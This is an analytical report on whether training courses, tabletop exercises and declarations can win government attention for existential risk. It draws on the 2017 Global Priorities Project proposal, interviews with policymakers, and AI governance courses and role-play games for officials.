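# Training Courses and Declarations as Ways to Win Government Attention for Existential Risk

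## The 2017 proposal and why governments neglected existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Commonly cited examples include large-scale nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers in the field have long complained that governments do little about such risks, and some have looked for ways to make officials and politicians take notice. One way is to teach officials about the subject. Another is to persuade prominent people, legislators or states to sign a statement about it. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report written by six researchers and funded by Finland's foreign ministry, recommended both, although the researchers doubted that either would have much direct effect.

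The Global Priorities Project counts a catastrophe as existential even if some people survive, provided they cannot rebuild society. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers death or harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Government attention means the time, staff, speech and agenda space that officials and politicians give to a subject. It is distinct from policy that reduces the risk, since a parliament can hold a hearing on engineered viruses without making any laboratory safer.

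Here, a training course means organised teaching for diplomats, civil servants, legislators or their staff, lasting from a single session to several weeks. An expert statement is a public text that scientists, executives or former leaders sign and address to governments. An intergovernmental declaration is a text that states agree on to express shared views or intentions, and it is not legally binding.

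The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose wording appears in the University of Oxford's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*, defines existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of this definition is contested. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, argues that defining existential risk by lost value ties the subject to one group's values, and that most people do not share them. This matters when drafting a declaration, because a government can commit to preventing human extinction without taking a view on what humanity's potential is, but would need such a view to commit to protecting that potential.

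### Why states underinvest

The economic explanation is that reducing existential risk is a public good. When someone lowers the chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic, everyone on Earth benefits, including the countries that paid nothing. Finland, for example, has less than a thousandth of the world's people. Suppose it pays the whole cost C of a measure worth B to the world, and that the benefit is spread evenly across everyone. Finns then receive less than B/1,000, so a government that considered only its own citizens would act only if B were more than a thousand times C. The world as a whole gains whenever B exceeds C. Measures between those two thresholds go undone unless states share the cost.

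The gap is wider because most of the people who would gain from humanity's survival do not exist yet and so have no vote. The Global Priorities Project calls this temporal free riding, because the living benefit from inaction while their descendants suffer the consequences. International law cannot force states to cooperate, since each state chooses whether to join an agreement. States have sometimes cooperated anyway. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals came into force in 1989, only a few years after scientists discovered the damage, and nearly every state has ratified it although no central body enforces it. The Global Priorities Project takes this as proof that such cooperation is possible, but grants that it may be much harder for many existential risks.

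Free riding explains why even a well-informed government would do too little. Psychological explanations concern what officials notice. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a human extinction. People also respond weakly to scale. A 1992 study asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the amount by only a tenth. This result may not apply to government decisions, and the 2017 proposal cites no comparable experiment on officials, so the psychological explanation is weaker than the economic one.

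Governments also neglect existential risk because no ministry is clearly responsible for it. A health ministry handles outbreaks and a defence ministry handles weapons, but neither is responsible for the possibility that one of these could end civilisation. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge describes public administrations as slow to pick up new issues, poor at managing risk and lacking in technical expertise. It also says that political systems give leaders little reason to look past the short run. The United Nations has a similar problem. Existential risk touches the mandates of many UN bodies, but in 2017 no office had the task of coordinating them. The UN's main agreement on disasters, the Sendai Framework, covers both small and large events but does not discuss existential ones.

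Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library and found 97 mentions of existential risks, 67 of which concerned nuclear war. The documents hardly mentioned other risks or existential risk as a category. Boyd and Wilson infer that this attention is inadequate. The count alone cannot establish that, because it doesn't measure how much attention would be adequate, but it does show that UN documents mention nuclear war far more often than any other existential risk.

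Governments may also have good reasons to neglect the subject. *Global existential risks*, a briefing from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, reports critics' argument that, apart from large-scale nuclear war, the familiar existential risks are too improbable or too far off to justify significant resources. Others warn that neglecting present problems would damage the institutions that must cope with later ones. The briefing does not take a side, and treats the dispute as a question of how governments should divide limited attention and money among threats that differ in how likely and how far off they are. If the critics are right about a given risk, a course that persuaded a ministry to give it higher priority would do harm by displacing something else. The public-goods argument does not settle this, because it shows that states will make too little effort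 but does not establish how much effort is right.

### How 107 ideas became three

The report grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute, the research group that Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that its members saw it as part of their work to make policymakers, entrepreneurs and the public, as well as academics, aware of issues that others had overlooked. They had addressed the British government before Finland's, when Beckstead and Ord (2014) made the case in *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies*, published in the annual report of the government's Chief Scientific Adviser.

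The Finnish project worked through diplomats. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs funded the work, which the Future of Humanity Institute did with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes doing the most good with limited resources. Their joint venture, the Global Priorities Project, brought twenty academics and policymakers from Britain, the United States, Germany, Finland and Sweden to Oxford on 8 and 9 February 2016. According to the institute, the participants produced more than 140 objectives for the next five to ten years and ranked three highest: side events on existential risk at gatherings such as Davos or the Munich Security Conference, a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies, and international planning for engineered pandemics. The institute also reported that the researchers held a full-day workshop in Helsinki with Finnish government agencies, then met with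 the Office of the President and with officials in policy planning and arms control.

The published report starts from a lower figure than the workshop did, 107 ideas. These came from the authors' own brainstorming, the February workshop and a June 2016 session with the Cambridge centre. The team removed duplicates, ideas too general to imply a course of action, ideas that only one particular actor could pursue, and ideas of no concern to the international community. Each member then scored the remainder independently and in random order, on difficulty, on value if carried out, and on the resources already going to it. The top fifteen went forward, along with two that had narrowly missed the cut but stood for categories otherwise absent. Closer study of those seventeen left six:

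- planning for engineered pandemics
- the World Bank's emergency fund for pandemics
- governance of geoengineering
- funding for research
- an agreement among scientific publishers on dangerous findings
- building international attention

After feedback from a workshop, the team dropped research funding from its recommendations and mentioned the World Bank fund only in passing. The three final recommendations covered geoengineering, pandemic planning and government attention to existential risk. None dealt specifically with AI.

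The course for diplomats began as one of the seventeen separate ideas, "Training in existential risks", which proposed a short course at a venue such as UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research. The team then made it a sub-point of building international attention, along with lobbying the UN, a UN centre for existential risk, and a proposal to count future generations in government cost-benefit analysis. The course therefore never received the deeper analysis that the six finalists did, and it takes up three paragraphs in the finished text.

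This was a careful way to sort opinions, but nobody tried out a course or a resolution and measured the result. The Oxford workshop had favoured objectives that build capacity, including research and ways to raise awareness among key actors, over direct measures such as persuading a large country to stockpile six months of food and fertiliser. The Future of Humanity Institute conceded that this preference might reflect the expertise of the participants, who researched and explained existential risk for a living.

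The report was launched at the Finnish Embassy in London. In Cherwell's *World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report* (2017), co-author John Halstead described the aim as suggesting things diplomats could do, and lead author Sebastian Farquhar spoke of working further with the Finnish government to put the three recommendations into effect. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the institute closed on 16 April 2024, after what its closing statement called "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university's philosophy faculty.

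### What the authors proposed and what they doubted

The 2017 proposal argues that efforts to build government attention to existential risk should start long before anyone needs a treaty, because states cooperate only when enough decision-makers agree, and decision-makers agree only on subjects they have noticed. Its model is climate change. Experts recognised a serious risk in the 1950s, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and the Paris conference came in 2015. Agreement is slow even on narrow subjects. A state first proposed restricting blinding laser weapons in 1986, and the protocol came into force twelve years later.

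The Global Priorities Project noted that well-known figures such as Martin Rees, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had already made public statements, and that UNESCO had adopted a declaration on future generations in 1997. But it wanted a statement that addressed existential risk explicitly and as a whole. It preferred the UN General Assembly, where a debate would be more likely to reach every member state. The Security Council was also a possibility, but its remit of peace and security might not cover human survival. At best, a resolution would acknowledge that humanity could go extinct, name some areas of concern, and express a wish to work together to reduce the risk.

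According to the report, such a resolution would probably have no noticeable direct effect, because most states would reduce risk only as much as they had already intended. Stronger wording that called on states to act would likely fare no better. The report did see indirect benefits. Negotiators could later cite the text as evidence of broad support, it might educate a wider audience, and many officials would have to learn about the subject in order to negotiate the wording. Drafting a declaration would therefore be partly a training course for people with a professional reason to pay attention, and a text written quickly by a few enthusiasts would lose much of that benefit. The University of Oxford's announcement of the report mentioned none of these reservations and said that a declaration "would help".

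The authors also considered a binding version. States could in theory make it a crime against humanity to recklessly and negligently create a significant risk of extinction. The authors advised against pursuing this because it would mean amending the statute of the International Criminal Court, which key states have not ratified.

The proposal for courses was modest, since institutions that already teach security policy to officials could add a day on existential risk. Its authors had taught a session at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, as part of an eight-week course on new issues in security. They thought a good course would set out the largest risks with proper uncertainty, explain why they matter, include steps the international community can take, and encourage participants to apply the material to their own jobs. An online version could reach more people. They expected behaviour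 to change little unless the teaching connected to participants' daily work. This condition is demanding. A diplomat who negotiates on biological weapons can use a day on engineered pathogens the following week, but it is hard to say what a trade attaché would do differently after the same lessons.

The 2017 proposal describes the effect of attention-building as extremely difficult to model. According to the proposal, every option could conceivably succeed on its own terms without producing anything tangible, and risk could conceivably fall by a large amount without any UN involvement, so the steps are neither necessary nor sufficient. The proposal also warns that awareness is hard to reverse once raised. It still recommends the work for people with unusually good opportunities or skills, because it might lead even one senior person to make preventing human extinction a personal mission.

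This is a bet on a rare large success. It may be sound, but it is hard to test, because both supporters and sceptics would expect most courses to produce no visible results. The authors acknowledged part of this problem. They expected the process to stall, or seem to stall, several times before it succeeded, and admitted that this makes it hard to know whether an approach is working. They also observed that the world has often acted on a danger only after a shared trauma, which in the case of extinction might come too late.

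### What sixteen policymakers told interviewers

The 2017 proposal was based mostly on outsiders' reasoning about officials. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams, two political scientists at the University of Warwick, interviewed sixteen people between late 2019 and 2020. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission; others came from civil society groups and companies. All had roles that covered the governance of AI or biotechnology, though not all worked on catastrophic threats. The interviewers began with trusted contacts and relevant organisations and then followed their recommendations, which got them access to some very senior people.

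The conversations lasted thirty to eighty minutes and followed a guide of open-ended questions about the person's work, the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current governance handles them, what stands in the way, and what part the public and other interested parties should play. Nathan and Hyams coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes as they went, without a hypothesis to test. They sorted the obstacles by whether they were at the level of individuals, institutions, or the wider society and economy.

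The first theme was scepticism about existing arrangements, which interviewees thought inadequate across technologies and institutions. A UN policy lead on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An author of AI policy was not sure what the response to a large international crisis involving AI would be. Several expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, one senior adviser predicted that the world would treat pandemic preparedness as the United States had treated homeland security before September 2001, and would see its importance only afterwards. Some of those already busy with concrete problems reacted differently. Asked about future threats during the first months of Covid-19, a British research official turned to practical lessons about keeping an operation small and nimble, with little red tape and a direct link to central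 government, and being willing to stop a project when the data change. Nathan and Hyams call this a problem-solving mindset and found it in several interviews.

Interviewees blamed governments' neglect of existential risk mainly on incentives. Public health agencies struggle to secure steady funding because nothing visible happens when prevention works. An international civil servant said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to mandates from member states, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies competing for budget, and have no incentive to look at risk. The health security lead said that in a pandemic, a government that produces a vaccine will serve its own citizens first, regardless of what it has signed. One person who had moved from government research to civil society was more sympathetic, comparing lawmakers to single parents with three jobs who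 have no room to think beyond the next thing. A few interviewees distrusted grand designs altogether, and one said that turf battles would defeat any "lovely system".

Most interviewees still thought that individuals could make a difference, chiefly through language and timing. An official who asks a finance ministry for money for "preparedness" will be pressed on what the word means and what the return is, and there is no standard answer. The international civil servant believed that small conversations with people who would later control large funds might be the most influential thing he or she ever did, but admitted there would be no way of knowing. The same person thought that people rarely change anything once political positions have hardened. The most concrete success was in Washington, where an interviewee who works to influence legislators convinced a senior aide to a member of Congress.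 Together they altered a small piece of wording in a directive, which sent a significant sum to ethics research. The interviewee said the member neither cared about nor understood the issue. This is the interviewee's own account of a personal success, but if it is accurate, one well-placed aide was enough, which supports the hope in the 2017 proposal about single converts.

People disagreed about the field's vocabulary. One person said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and sounds too far out to officials who work on ordinary risk, and that "tail end risk mitigation" might fit their concepts better. Another hoped that in three to five years people could tell a four-star general "I work on global catastrophic and existential risk" without looking like "a doomsday prepper". Several said that articles and speeches by prominent figures were influential, such as Henry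 Kissinger's 2018 essay on AI.

The last theme was that interviewees preferred action outside government. They put their hopes in scientists' codes of conduct, incentives for researchers to work on safety, companies, and the financial system. One warned that strict rules in a single country could drive laboratories to another. Scholars often propose commissioners for future generations and similar reforms, but no interviewee raised these unprompted.

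Nathan and Hyams use this to distinguish two kinds of neglect. One is almost accidental and arises because the subject lacks accepted terms, falls between departments and is displaced by more immediate work. People inside institutions can fix these problems. The other kind comes from elections and from military and economic competition, and here the interviews identified obstacles but no opportunities. They also draw a comparison with climate policy, where senior decision-makers have accepted the science for years without acting decisively, which suggests that informing officials may not be enough.

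Sixteen people cannot represent all policymakers, as the authors acknowledge. Recruitment through trusted contacts also favours people willing to talk to academics about catastrophe, and everyone in the sample already worked on technologies that might cause one. The study is therefore good evidence of what such people see as obstacles, but poor evidence of how many officials have never heard of existential risk, since hardly any of those officials could have been in the sample.

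### Which obstacles a course or a declaration could remove

Taken together, the 2017 analysis and the interviews yield five separate obstacles inside governments. The two tools act on different ones.

| Obstacle | Training course | Statement or declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: the official has not met the subject | Yes, for those who attend | Partly, mainly for those who negotiate or sign it |
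| Fear of ridicule: raising it looks eccentric | Only among classmates | Yes, if the signatories carry weight |
| No mandate: it is nobody's job | No | Only if states agree to it and it assigns a task |
| Short horizons: budgets, elections and news reward the near term | No | Hardly |
| No available action: the official sees nothing to do | Yes, if it teaches steps that fit the job | Only if it names a specific step |

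Courses address ignorance more directly than any other obstacle to government attention, but ignorance is also the obstacle with the least evidence. The Global Priorities Project asserted in 2017 that most international decision-makers were not particularly aware of existential risk, but it did not survey them.

Private knowledge does not remove the fear of ridicule. An official may find the argument convincing and still keep quiet for fear of what colleagues will think. That official needs common knowledge, which means that people know something, know that others know it, and know that the others know this too. A public declaration signed by respected people can create common knowledge across a whole government at once, which a training course cannot do. But a teacher can adapt the wording to each audience, saying "tail end risk mitigation" to one and "extinction" to another, while a declaration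 has the same wording for everyone.

Mandates are harder to secure because only states can grant them. One interviewee said that UN staff respond to mandates from member states. In such a system, an enthusiastic official without a mandate has no authority to act on what a course has taught, and scientists and executives cannot grant that authority by signing a letter. Even the resolution that the 2017 authors thought achievable would only have expressed concern, without giving any office a budget or a task.

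Training courses and declarations do not change how soon a minister faces an election. A declaration might help slightly by giving the minister something to cite when defending a long-term programme against cuts.

The obstacle that organisers most often overlook may be that officials have nothing practical to do about existential risk. Existential risks from new technology are unprecedented, and few existing governance tools apply to them. The interviews suggest that working officials turn quickly to what they can achieve, so a course that only describes the size of the danger gives them nothing to act on. The officials whom Nathan and Hyams met had most to say about changing a definition, a budget line or a clause in a directive. The 2017 proposal likewise called for courses to include practical steps and to connect with daily routines.

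The list does not include competition between states. A government could understand the danger, discuss it without embarrassment, make an office responsible for it and know what to do, and still not act because a rival might not do the same. Removing that obstacle requires an agreement that changes what the rival does, and a non-binding text can at most help states reach one.

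## Courses and exercises for officials

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which trains people who work on international security, was teaching existential risk at about the time the 2017 proposal recommended such teaching. It had included a session by the proposal's authors in its eight-week programme. On 19 and 20 January 2017 it also ran a separate two-day course, "Strategic Foresight and Existential Risks", for staff of national departments, international organisations and think tanks. CSER's academic project manager, Haydn Belfield, spoke about how governments obtain scientific advice and how international organisations cooperate. The other speakers included Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Secretary-General of the World Meteorological Organization, and the head of the Biological Weapons Convention's support office. Participants could hear a researcher describe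 a catastrophe and then ask the people who ran the relevant institutions what a government could do about it.

Organisers of such a course have to persuade officials to come, decide what to teach them, connect the material to their jobs, and arrange some contact afterwards. They often fail at the first step.

### Getting officials to attend

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank that opened in Geneva in 2021, set out to teach UN staff and diplomats. According to EA Funds' *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a page for donors, the training was meant to give participants practice in making decisions as a group and to teach them about extreme risks and why reducing them matters. The institute believed that officials already had more information than they could process.

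In a spring 2022 account of its first year, the Simon Institute describes how hard it was to reach officials. Its staff interviewed 28 experts to prepare training on existential risk and decision-making for a UN forum in July 2021. Covid-19 forced the forum online and ruled out the planned two-hour workshop, so the institute instead gave a talk on the behavioural science of evidence-based decisions. It held an in-person public event on biological catastrophes alongside a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, but pandemic restrictions kept attendance low.

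The institute had also designed a three-hour tabletop exercise, in which officials discuss what they would do at each stage of an imagined outbreak of an engineered pathogen. Diplomats had little time for it, and many would have needed security clearance to take part. The institute concluded that it should run the exercise where diplomats already train, such as at national missions and in existing courses, rather than invite them to its own events.

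The institute counted 18 events and 504 attendees for the year, but many of the attendees were not officials. Its list of events includes ten talks, nearly all to universities, research centres and effective altruism groups. Its two-day online workshop with the Cambridge centre had about thirty participants, half of them existential-risk researchers and half people who manage risk in international organisations. The workshop therefore reached about fifteen people with policy jobs, which is a better guide than the annual total to how many one such workshop can reach.

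Three years after its founding, the institute joined two larger hosts, the UN's own training institute and Costa Rica's mission to the UN, to offer a course on AI governance in New York on 6 and 7 February 2024 (UNITAR, 2024). More than sixty people from dozens of countries came. The hosts' standing and the timing probably helped attract them. The participants' governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology that covers AI, and the organisers presented the course as preparation for those talks.

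For other courses, individuals apply themselves. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is free, takes 40 hours over six days or six weeks, and meets online in small groups. BlueDot lists the European Commission, the UN and NATO among its alumni's employers, though some of those alumni may have joined public bodies only after the course. Open enrolment also tends to attract people who already care about the subject, whereas an ambassador's invitation can reach a delegate who has never thought about it. Price also limits who enrols. Columbia University's SIPA offers its *AI Governance* programme with the UN's training institute. The reduced fees for alumni and groups are $4,316 online and $5,516 in person, which a large ministry can afford more easily than a small mission.

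### What they learn and what happens afterwards

The Simon Institute found in its first year that talk of existential risk put off officials who preferred to discuss progress. Others found the proposed solutions too techno-utopian and hard to reconcile with living within the planet's limits. Many officials also understood probability less well than the institute had expected, and did not see why they should attend to unlikely dangers when so many present ones seemed serious. The teachers used Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine as examples that everyone recognised, and argued that things could easily be worse. Some UN bodies discuss problems in terms of security and others in terms of development or human rights, so the institute changed its wording to suit each, but worried that this might cause confusion.

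The institute narrowed its work to AI in 2023. Digital Watch's profile, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, lists what the institute has taught since then: a three-part briefing series for missions in Geneva, courses in New York in English and French, live demonstrations of what AI systems can do, and sessions on single topics such as the governance of computing power. The institute has also run workshops for diplomats negotiating the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

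The 2024 course in New York had four sessions. The first was a technical introduction to AI. The second covered risks and opportunities and included an exercise in building scenarios. The third compared ways of governing AI, on the view that such a varied technology needs several. The fourth covered the UN's role, and an adviser from the office of the UN's technology envoy took part. UNITAR's summary of the course does not mention extinction or catastrophe. The institute's concerns include rogue AI systems and a loss of human control, so the session on risk may well have covered these, but they were at most a fraction of a programme about governance in general.

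Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations, gave a longer course to officials and diplomats from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in December 2025. According to Clingendael's *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026), it took place online over four days and covered civil and military AI governance, national security, disinformation, and the use of AI in diplomats' own work. Throughout the course, participants worked in groups to identify the AI-related risks that mattered most to their own institutions, judge how useful the existing rules were, and look for practical steps to take in their daily work. This comes close to following the 2017 advice that teaching would change little unless it connected to participants' jobs. But it also lets participants choose which risks to focus on, and a foreign ministry may well decide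 that forged videos are more pressing than the loss of control over AI.

Few courses for serving officials can match the depth of a university course. At Harvard Kennedy School, a school of public policy, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall teaches a semester-long course on existential and catastrophic risks, from nuclear proliferation to biological threats that AI makes possible. Students write policy analyses alone and in groups, and take part in simulations of high-level decision-making and public communication. The examples are largely American. The course has more time than a two-day workshop to cover uncertainty and the political and commercial pressures on decision-makers, but its participants are students from across the university, so any effect on policy will mostly come years later, when some of them hold office.

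AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that began work in 2024, has tried several ways of working with officials in its region. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* describes a 12-week pilot fellowship in AI safety and governance for junior researchers and government staff in Southeast Asia. Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025) describes another project, in which leaders work through scenarios such as an AI arms race or an accident with a misaligned system, and write "Preparedness Playbooks" for them. The organisation also held six roundtables with government officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) draws on these roundtables for its recommendations to ASEAN governments.

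AI Safety Asia has been unusually specific about follow-up. In a request to donors for $60,000, it proposed a 55-minute session on crisis diplomacy for ministers and senior officials at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The session would cover how governments should coordinate when an AI incident crosses borders. At the end, organisers would ask who was interested in going further. They would arrange two or three private calls with those governments, starting within two weeks, and send everyone a confidential memo of two to four pages within ten working days. AI Safety Asia would consider the project a success if it was then developing three or four proposals with governments or institutions and a senior decision-maker had backed at least one.

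This standard is stricter than most, because the project could visibly fail to meet it. In a press release thirteen days after the 17 February session, AI Safety Asia (2026) describes the crises that the speakers discussed, including a faked video that damages relations between states before anyone can verify it, and a cyberattack that spreads through several countries. The press release names no proposal that a government had taken up, although thirteen days may have been too soon for that. It also says the organisation has "engaged" more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries since 2024. The number of officials trained cannot be inferred from that figure, because these professionals need not be officials and a person can be engaged without taking a course.

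| Programme | Audience | Length | Main content | Host or funder | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2017 | Staff of governments, international organisations and think tanks | 2 days | Existential risk, foresight, international institutions | The centre | Not stated |
| Simon Institute workshop with the Cambridge centre, 2021–22 | Researchers and international risk managers | 2 days, online | Connecting research on catastrophic risk with policy | The two organisations | About 30 |
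| New York course on AI governance, 2024 | Diplomats at UN missions | 4 sessions | How AI works, risks, governance, UN talks | UN training institute, Costa Rica, Simon Institute | Over 60 |
| Clingendael, 2025 | ASEAN officials and diplomats | 4 days, online | AI governance, security, disinformation, AI in diplomacy | Clingendael; funder not stated | Not stated |
| AI Safety Asia fellowship | Junior researchers and government staff | 12 weeks | AI safety and policy research | AI Safety Asia | Not stated |
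| Harvard Kennedy School | University students | 1 semester | Existential and catastrophic risks, leadership | The university | Not stated |

Organisers also say little about what participants learned. The Simon Institute reports that 80 people came to an event on information overload and rated it good or excellent, but people can enjoy an event without learning from it, and measuring what they learned takes a controlled comparison.

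### Courses on using AI

Courses that teach officials to use AI are much easier to find. The UN's training centre for information technology in Asia and the Pacific (APCICT) ran a three-day course in Manila in January 2026 at the request of the Philippine Senate. According to APCICT's *AI Essentials for Policymakers and Civil Servants*, the course taught officials how to write effective instructions for AI systems and how to use these systems ethically in their daily work. APCICT's *AI Essentials for Policymakers and Civil Servants Training* describes a two-day programme in Turkmenistan that July for senior officials who were preparing a national AI strategy. The programme included risk management, but the risks were those of deploying AI across government and industry.

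The Geneva Graduate Institute offers a similar course in which diplomats and other professionals try out AI tools in simulated negotiations and learn to notice bias and over-reliance. Administrators also receive training. More than 30 civil servants from 12 countries went to Seoul in October 2025 to learn how South Korea uses AI in digital government (UNDP, 2025).

The US AI Training Act of 2022 requires the Office of Management and Budget to offer AI training to the federal acquisition workforce, the staff who buy and manage technology for government agencies. The training must cover how AI works, its potential benefits to the government, its risks, safe and trustworthy AI, and trends in national security. The only risks the act names are discrimination and threats to privacy. A teacher could include catastrophic risk under the required topics, but the act doesn't require it.

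Some programmes are harder to classify. The University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Diplomacy* covers regulation and geopolitics and includes a half-day crisis simulation. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab* is a new programme to support the officials who would negotiate future agreements on frontier AI, the most capable systems. The Star's *Advancing AI partnerships* (2026) reports on a China–ASEAN training programme on frontier AI technology and governance, at which a Malaysian speaker praised the region's new AI safety network. Engineering associations and universities organised the programme, although its name sounds diplomatic.

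The spread of AI training may not show that governments are paying attention to existential risk. A senator's aide who has spent three days on prompt engineering counts as an official trained in AI, but may never have heard the argument that AI could end civilisation. Courses on using AI might still make officials more receptive to that argument, because someone who has watched a system do part of their job may find claims about later systems easier to believe. The Simon Institute's live demonstrations of AI may have the same effect, although it has published no evidence that they do.

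### How an exercise differs from a lecture

In 2017 the Global Priorities Project recommended exercises as part of pandemic planning, separately from its recommendation on government attention, but it expected their main effect to be greater awareness. Most exercises are tabletop ones, and the Project advised starting with those. It also described two more demanding kinds. In a functional exercise, participants carry out some of the tasks, usually to test how several organisations work together. A full-scale exercise involves everyone named in an emergency plan and moves real staff and equipment. The Project also found that the outbreaks in existing exercises were mostly natural, and that planners who did imagine a deliberate attack tended to choose a known disease such as smallpox or plague over an engineered one.

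Two ministries may learn in a lecture that they must share information in an emergency. But in an exercise, each may wait for the other to act first, and both then discover that nobody had decided who was in charge. The 2017 paper suggests that international exercises could expose such gaps, including missing expertise, agreements that states need to reach beforehand, and weak communication. Exercises also give officials specific problems to fix when they return to work.

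Exercises about AI are harder to design because nobody has a plan for the arrival of very advanced systems, so there is no plan to test. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build such systems, therefore aims to teach players about the situation. It began as an unstructured exercise among researchers at Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. By the time of *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), the game's designers had run 30 events and wanted to use it to supplement research and to share findings with people who work on AI policy.

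Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, explain how the game works. The players form four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. Each turn then runs as follows:

- Every team divides its research effort among possible advances in AI, and chooses up to two policy actions, which players are free to invent.
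- The teams commit to these choices without knowing what the others have decided, and can ask the facilitator to keep a choice secret.
- The facilitator works out all the results together, sometimes with a roll of a die, and tells the players what has happened in the world.

Research moves the teams towards "radically transformative AI", the most advanced technology in the game. Their chances of carrying out a policy depend on their budget and their soft, military and cyber power. In the online version, each team has its own conditions for victory, but under some conditions everyone loses. The limit of two policy actions forces teams to decide what deserves their attention. A team playing the American government often uses both actions on winning the next election and has none left for AI.

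Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. They reported that espionage was widespread, that company teams often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority themselves, and that government policy was slow and mostly reactive. When one country was about to win the race, its rival sometimes used military force to stop it. Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate. Players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns, and about catastrophe later. The facilitators believed that the game could change players' minds considerably, and that it let professionals talk openly about ideas that might seem too speculative at work.

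Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that these are impressions. The facilitators designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the study, and they filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. A separate study using surveys and interviews of players was still unpublished. The shift from privacy to catastrophe is especially weak evidence of changed beliefs. The technology becomes more powerful as the game progresses, so players would have to discuss larger dangers towards the end even if they had not changed their minds about the real world.

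There is also little sign that officials played. Five of the 43 games took place at effective altruism conferences. The other 38 were for existing groups, which the study sorts into AI companies, insurers, think tanks and charities, university courses, other training courses, academic groups, student groups and "other". The list does not include government departments, although officials may have taken part through a training course or one of the three groups under "other". In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Groups found the game by word of mouth, so it mostly reached people who were already close to the subject.

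The facilitators found that players who met in person were more engaged and inventive than those online, who were more easily distracted by email. This counts against the online format that Clingendael and the Simon Institute used. The facilitators thought policymakers might get more from narrower games about a specific risk, or from longer ones with more formal rules, than from a broad game like theirs. They also concluded that changing how governments and companies handle AI takes more than information or lobbying, because governments and companies respond to incentives that a game does not change.

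### Whose priorities the trainers bring

Much of the money for teaching about existential risk has come from donors who already regard it as one of the world's most important problems. The Long Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, initially paid for the 2024 study of Intelligence Rising. *How to save the world*, by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, describes a network for new specialists in existential risk. The European Leadership Network, a charity made up of past, present and future European leaders, convenes the group, which started with two years of money from the MacArthur Foundation as the foundation was ending its funding of work on nuclear issues. One objection is that officials may mistake private donors' ranking of the world's problems for neutral instruction. *Democratising Risk* makes a similar complaint, that the field's definitions reflect one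 group's values.

The Simon Institute's account of its first year gives this objection some support. The institute told readers in the effective altruism movement that it had a rare chance to "inculcate longtermism and existential risk reduction" in the bodies that represent the whole world. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, and many people reject it. The institute also spent months talking with "value-aligned funders" to agree on strategy, and accepted a condition not to seek other grants above 100,000 Swiss francs until March 2022. Its main donors thus had a say in its direction and in whether it could seek large grants elsewhere.

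But those donors were not pressing the institute to move faster. It asked EA Funds, which makes grants from donations by effective altruists, for about $600,000 and received $46,000. The institute believed the donors feared that an organisation with little experience might do harm by approaching policymakers clumsily, and that they wanted more evidence before paying for its larger plans. Some of its money came from outside the movement. The Swiss government agreed to pay 50,000 francs for a project on existential risk and international law, and a Geneva body that links science and policy was to provide 30,000 for the pandemic exercise.

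In response to worries about its influence, the institute said that it worked with subject experts whenever it put forward policy ideas, rather than making recommendations by itself, and that it concentrated on bringing people together and helping officials understand risk. It added that longtermists who knew international policymaking had told it that its work was not especially risky, while those less familiar with the UN worried more.

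This answers the charge of lobbying for particular policies well, but not the objection about priorities. A trainer who recommends nothing has still decided that a diplomat should spend the afternoon on engineered pathogens rather than malaria. The people who judged the risk to be low also shared the institute's outlook. The restraint did not last either, since by 2025, according to Digital Watch, the institute was recommending how the UN should design its scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, and was privately supporting individual policymakers.

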